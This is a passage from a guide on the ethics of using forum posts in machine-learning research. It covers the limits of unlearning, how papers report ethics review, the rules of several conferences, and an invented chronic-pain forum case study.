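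Unlearning may be possible despite these results, and making a model less likely to repeat someone's address is still worthwhile. But passing a test is weak evidence that the information is gone. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that testing can never certify its removal, though trying many ways of reaching the same information gives stronger evidence than trying one.

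A post may also survive outside the model. Many chatbots look up stored documents or keep notes from earlier conversations, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone can't show that data has been removed from such a system. If the woman asks to withdraw her post, the developer can delete it from those stores and leave it out of the next version, but should also tell her that the current model may still retain some of what she wrote.

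## Writing and judging the ethics case for a forum dataset

Outsiders can judge a team's choices about collecting and protecting forum posts only if the team reports them, and many researchers report very little. Of the 727 academic papers that used Reddit data up to April 2020, 101 mentioned an ethics board or ethics review. Among those 101, most that did not use interviews or surveys described their work as exempt, often without making clear whether a board or the researchers themselves had decided this.

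| What researchers included in the paper | Papers | Share of the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotations from users | 207 | 28.5% |
| A mention of ethics review | 101 | 13.9% |
| Identifiable usernames | 68 | 9.4% |
| A statement that they were sharing the dataset | 54 | 7.4% |
| A mention of seeking consent | 44 | 6.1% |
| Quotations they said they had paraphrased | 18 | 2.5% |

More papers printed usernames than mentioned asking anyone for consent. Of the 44 that mentioned consent, 31 involved surveys or interviews. Some teams may have had an ethics review without mentioning it, because many fields don't expect authors to report one. The count also ends before NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to consider ethics in 2021, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

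Later studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Remember the Human*, Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) examined 134 Reddit papers that did discuss ethics and still found gaps. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), which concerns research on the scientific paper archive arXiv, notes that social media researchers mostly argue that they don't need consent or ethics board approval to use public data.

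The same study looked at 35 papers that used a ready-made dataset of citations between arXiv papers, and most had no ethics section. But every paper that searched arXiv files for accidentally published secrets had an ethics statement, of 420 to 1,098 words. Researchers may think less about ethics when someone else has collected the data. A team that downloads an old Reddit archive could easily make the same mistake.

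### What the usual sentence has to prove

Ethics sections about Reddit data often argue that the data is public, the researchers bypassed no barrier and the users are anonymous. *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026) is a typical example. The team used public posts, followed Reddit's terms, removed usernames, links and subreddit names, and concluded that its institution's guidelines didn't require board approval. A careless team could truthfully make much the same claims, so a reviewer needs to know what supports each one.

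**The data is public.** The team should show that anyone could read the posts without an account, both when people wrote them and when the team collected them, and that the forum had not asked researchers to stay away. *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021) goes further and asserts that Reddit users were "fully aware of the public nature" of their posts. The lack of a password is poor evidence of what users knew, and most respondents in the Twitter survey hadn't known that researchers sometimes use tweets. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of mental health posts on Twitter, is more cautious and acknowledges that people may not expect anyone to analyse their experiences at scale.

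Even good evidence that posts are public doesn't justify everything a team might do with them. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) follows what individual Reddit users wrote before and after they disclosed one of eight conditions. It justifies this by saying that the posts were public, that the researchers had no contact with the users, and that their institution "suggests" such work needs no review. None of this addresses the risk of assembling each person's posts into a timeline.

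**The ethics case should show that the researchers bypassed no barrier.** The team should say when and how it collected the posts, whether it logged in, and what robots.txt and the terms of service allowed at the time. If it used an archive, it should also explain how the archive's maker got the posts. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity workers, took Reddit posts from an archival service "in accordance with the platform's terms", without making clear which terms apply. *What Parents Can See* (2026), on teenagers' use of AI companions, explains that the archive Arctic Shift redistributes Reddit posts without a licence and that Reddit's user agreement still covers them. A reviewer may still doubt that the agreement permits the study, but knows which terms to check.

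Archives complicate claims about deletion too. *r/ADHD* (2026) used a copy of Pushshift's archive to study how people with ADHD manage their time. It excluded posts that users had deleted before the archive copied them, but this doesn't help people who deleted their posts afterwards.

**The users are anonymous.** This usually means that people posted under pseudonyms and the team removed those names. To show that strangers can't easily find the people who posted, the team should try to find them itself. The dataset on bioethical controversies could fail this test because it includes the text of people's comments.

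Paraphrased quotations need testing as well. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle describes testing two automatic rewording services by searching Google for the reworded posts and asking 19 people how faithful they were to the originals. A team can run both checks before it submits a paper. People in small groups can also be identifiable even when a paper quotes no one. *Cyber Exodus* left r/ciso, a subreddit for heads of information security, out of its comparisons because only 12 posts there showed symptoms of burnout, and readers might have recognised someone from the figures.

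A team can also undo its own safeguards. *What Parents Can See* paraphrases its excerpts and prints no post identifiers, so that readers can't trace the people who wrote the posts, many of them minors. But the researchers plan to publish the identifiers of every post they kept so that others can rebuild the dataset, and those identifiers lead to the original posts.

### Who decided that the study needed no review

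Authors often say that their study didn't need approval from an ethics board. Readers can judge this claim better if they know who decided that approval was unnecessary. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people with bipolar disorder, names the Lancaster University committee that approved it and gives the date and reference number. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), an audit of visualisation papers that involved human participants, checked for both a claim of approval and a reference number. Reviewers of forum studies could check for both too.

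Whether a study needs formal ethics approval depends partly on where the team works. *Social Contagion in COVID-19 Discussions within the Belgian Reddit Community* (2025) had no formal review because Belgian law requires review only for medical experiments, animal studies and research with possible military or other harmful uses. A British committee reviewed the bipolar study, which also used public Reddit posts. A lack of formal review is therefore weak evidence that a study was either careless or safe.

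Some teams do more than their board requires. The institution decided that *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on chatbots, was not human subjects research. The team still treated the posts as sensitive because some posters might be minors and some had written about self-harm. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) qualified for self-exemption under its board's guidelines, but the team asked the ethics committee for informal advice anyway. Any team could ask for such advice, which may reveal problems that a yes-or-no ruling on exemption would miss.

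*X-pressing Intimacy* states that the researchers obtained neither approval nor an exemption. Reviewers can reasonably object to that, but they should give some credit for the honesty. If they punish a frank admission but accept a vague phrase like "our institution suggests", authors will learn to write vaguely about ethics approval.

### What reviewers ask for

Much internet research doesn't fit the legal definition of human subjects research, which leaves researchers largely on their own, as Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues explain in *AoIR Ethics In Action* (2025). The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has published ethics guidelines since 2002. The third version, from 2019, covers big data, AI and every stage of a project, and considers how to protect the researchers themselves, according to AoIR's *Reminder* (2026).

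The guidelines are meant to help people make decisions, so a claim to have followed them is uninformative unless the team explains what it decided. The Belgian team concludes that its study follows them because the data came from a public subreddit and the published results were aggregated and anonymised. A reviewer would learn more if the team described the choices it found difficult.

Conferences have more power over authors because they can reject papers. The table compares the current rules of NeurIPS (2026) with those of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, and ICWSM, the social media conference. The ICWSM wording comes from its 2024 checklist. Its 2026 rules still required an ethics checklist, according to CySoc's *What are Cyber Social Threats*.

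| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | ICWSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask for explicit consent, or explain why the team was unable to | Discuss whether and how the team obtained it, and justify the legal basis for going without | Discuss whether and how the team obtained it |
| Ethics board | Follow the institution's process if the research directly interacts with people | State whether a board approved the data collection or found it exempt | Mention approvals when describing risks to research participants |
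| Identifying details | Minimise them, unless people have given informed consent | Explain how the team checked for them, and discuss possible harms if a search could identify people | Discuss whether the data contains them |
| Release | Provide a licence, and protect sensitive data more strongly | Keep later uses compatible with the terms on which the team got the data | Provide a datasheet, and discuss how to make the data easy to find and reuse |

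These rules differ most clearly on consent. Read literally, the NeurIPS rule would not excuse a team that could write to every post's author but thought a public notice would work better. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) are more flexible because they let researchers explain why going without consent might be ethically appropriate, using a public forum as the example. The older wording suits forum research better, because a team often has to choose between imperfect methods and should have to defend its choice.

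The NeurIPS rule on ethics board review concerns direct interaction with people, so a team could collect thousands of posts about depression without needing a review under that rule. But the NeurIPS consent rule explicitly covers publicly available data. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark made from existing public tables, answers the NeurIPS question about ethics boards with "N/A" because its sources are public. A team with a forum dataset might be able to give the same answer, but it would still have to explain why it didn't ask for consent.

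FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, warns that an ethics board's approval may not be enough, and its chairs can judge the ethics of a submission themselves. This rule is sensible for machine learning because a US board may not consider how others could later use a model.

Openness causes another conflict, because permanent public copies of a dataset help researchers check results but are bad for people who later delete their posts. ICWSM asks how authors will make new datasets "FAIR" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), and NeurIPS encourages authors to use a repository that will preserve data for the long term. Neither conference strictly requires permanent public copies. NeurIPS accepts a justification for not using such a repository, and ICWSM's programme chairs asked Zenodo to suspend downloads of the Discord Unveiled messages. A team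 could publish a full description of its dataset and keep the posts under restricted access.

ACL Rolling Review also warns that some sources forbid anyone to infer protected characteristics, including health status, from their data. A team building a classifier to detect depression therefore has to check what the platform's terms allow it to predict, as well as what they allow it to collect.

### How conferences enforce the rules

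Authors don't have to give the ideal answer to every checklist question. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of datasets that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" with a proper justification. A misleading checklist is riskier, because ACL Rolling Review can reject the paper without a full review. It has also made the checklists of accepted papers public since EMNLP 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so people who recognise their forum in a paper can compare the team's answers with what they saw there.

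NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if its authors broke the code of ethics. But it sends a paper to ethics reviewers only if somebody raises a concern during the technical review, and by then the team has usually collected the posts and trained the model. Reviewers can still ask the team to withhold the text or remove usernames, but they can't give forum members the chance to refuse before their posts are collected. A team should therefore draft its ethics statement before collecting anything, while it can still change a plan that it finds hard to defend in writing.

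### A chronic-pain forum

In an invented example, a team at a US university wants to train a classifier to recognise descriptions of bad reactions to painkillers so that drug-safety researchers can count them. It chooses a chronic-pain forum where 18,000 authors have written 400,000 posts. Of the posts, 250,000 are open, 120,000 are members-only and 30,000 are private.

The team leaves out the members-only and private areas because the open posts contain enough examples. It also leaves out 40,000 open posts from a crisis board, where people in severe distress may not have been thinking about who else could read them. This second exclusion weakens the research because the classifier will be trained on fewer examples of drug reactions that affect mood.

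That leaves 210,000 posts on 21,000 pages. The forum's robots.txt file allows crawlers on the open boards and specifies a ten-second delay between requests, so the crawl will take about 58 hours. The team spreads it over eight nights, when fewer members are online.

Before starting, the team describes the plan to its ethics board, which decides in writing that the project is not human subjects research. The team also writes to the forum's administrators, who agree to display a notice. The team records its other choices as follows.

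| Choice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Don't ask every author | If only about 5 per cent agreed, as in the earlier example, the data would mostly represent active members |
| Notice | Display it for four weeks before collection, with a private opt-out form | Active members can refuse without having to object in public |
| robots.txt | Obey it, including the delay | The forum runs on one small server |
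| Deletion | Check every page again before training, and destroy the text two years after collection | Someone who deletes a post about her health shouldn't remain in the training data |
| Release | Publish the code and totals, but no posts or post identifiers | People could search for the text, and the identifiers would lead to patients |

Forty-one authors opt out. People on forums often quote the post they are answering, so the team has to find and delete the quoted copies of these authors' posts as well as the originals. The second check takes another 58 hours. After removing 1,300 posts by people who opted out and 2,900 that had disappeared from the forum, the team has 205,800 left.

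The decision on consent is the easiest to criticize. Many authors left the forum years ago and never saw the notice, and some of them would have refused. The team can reply that the project serves people with chronic pain, uses only open posts, and will not let anyone outside the team read them. These reasons are enough for the project to go ahead. They would not justify publishing the posts, because the people who missed the notice would then face a much larger risk. The team should ask each author for consent before publishing.

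The team could describe all this in about 150 words:

> We trained a classifier to recognise bad reactions to painkillers, using 205,800 posts from the open boards of a chronic-pain forum. We collected them without an account, obeyed robots.txt and waited ten seconds between requests. We excluded members-only and private areas and an open crisis board, so the classifier may miss reactions that affect mood. Our ethics board decided that this was not human subjects research. We did not ask each author for consent because we expected few replies, mostly from active members. The administrators displayed our notice for four weeks, and we removed the posts of 41 people who opted out. Many former members will not have seen the notice. Before training, we checked the forum again and removed deleted posts. People could trace the remaining text to its authors by searching for it, so we quote nobody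 and release only code and totals. We will share the classifier only with drug-safety researchers and destroy the text after two years.

The statement doesn't name the forum, which makes the people who posted there harder to find but also stops readers from checking the forum's rules. The team can offer the name to the conference's ethics reviewers in confidence. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review tell authors not to identify their institution when they first submit a paper, so the review board's name and reference number can wait until the final version.

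### If the forum's rules forbid research

If the forum's rules include "No research on this forum", the team should no longer collect the posts by default, because members may have written more freely expecting researchers to stay away. The team could still write the usual sentence unchanged, since the posts are public, the crawler wouldn't have to bypass a barrier, and the users have pseudonyms. Its ethics board might well reach the same decision as it would without the rule.

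A notice with an opt-out wouldn't solve this, because members would have to act to keep a protection the forum had already promised them. The team should ask the administrators whether they would allow the study, and choose another forum if they refuse or don't answer.

The administrators can lift the ban for future posts, but they can't consent on behalf of people who relied on it in the past. The team should use those older posts only if their authors opt in. With 4.8 per cent agreeing, that might leave about 10,000 of the 210,000 posts, assuming the people who agree have written as much as everyone else. The team might manage with a smaller classifier or decide the project is no longer worthwhile.

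The exact wording of the rule matters. Some forums forbid only research that the moderators haven't authorised. The subreddit r/IndianCountry, for example, has asked researchers to fill in a form for its moderators to review. Members there know that the moderators may approve some studies, so the team could go back to its original plan once it had permission. A rule against posting surveys is narrower still, and doesn't clearly cover a team that only reads posts. If the team isn't sure which kind of rule applies, it should ask before collecting anything.

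The decision could change again if a painkiller manufacturer ran the forum and had banned research to hide complaints about its drug. The manufacturer's refusal would then deserve less weight, as a platform's does when researchers audit it. The team would still owe the patients the same care, and should first invite them to send in their own posts.

### Signs of a weak case

Reviewers rarely have time to investigate a forum themselves, but they can often spot problems in the paper. Any of the following is a good reason to question the authors, who may have left out details for lack of space. If they can't answer, the reviewer should recommend against releasing the dataset.

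- The ethics section would fit any other forum paper. A team that has thought about people with chronic pain should be able to name a risk that wouldn't apply to people discussing car repairs.
- The authors answer the question about consent by saying that the data is public. That may help to explain why they thought consent unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't ask.
- They mention an opt-out but not where they announced it, how long it lasted or how many people used it. An opt-out on a laboratory's own website offers forum members almost nothing.
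- They kept information that the task doesn't need, such as usernames in a dataset for a classifier that reads one post at a time.
- Every risk they discuss comes from somebody else misusing the work. The team's own decision to publish the posts may be the greater danger.
- They used a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, without saying so. NeurIPS allows this only for audits or critical assessment.
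- The paper and the checklist disagree, for instance when the authors promise in one to protect people's identities and link in the other to a file of their complete posts.
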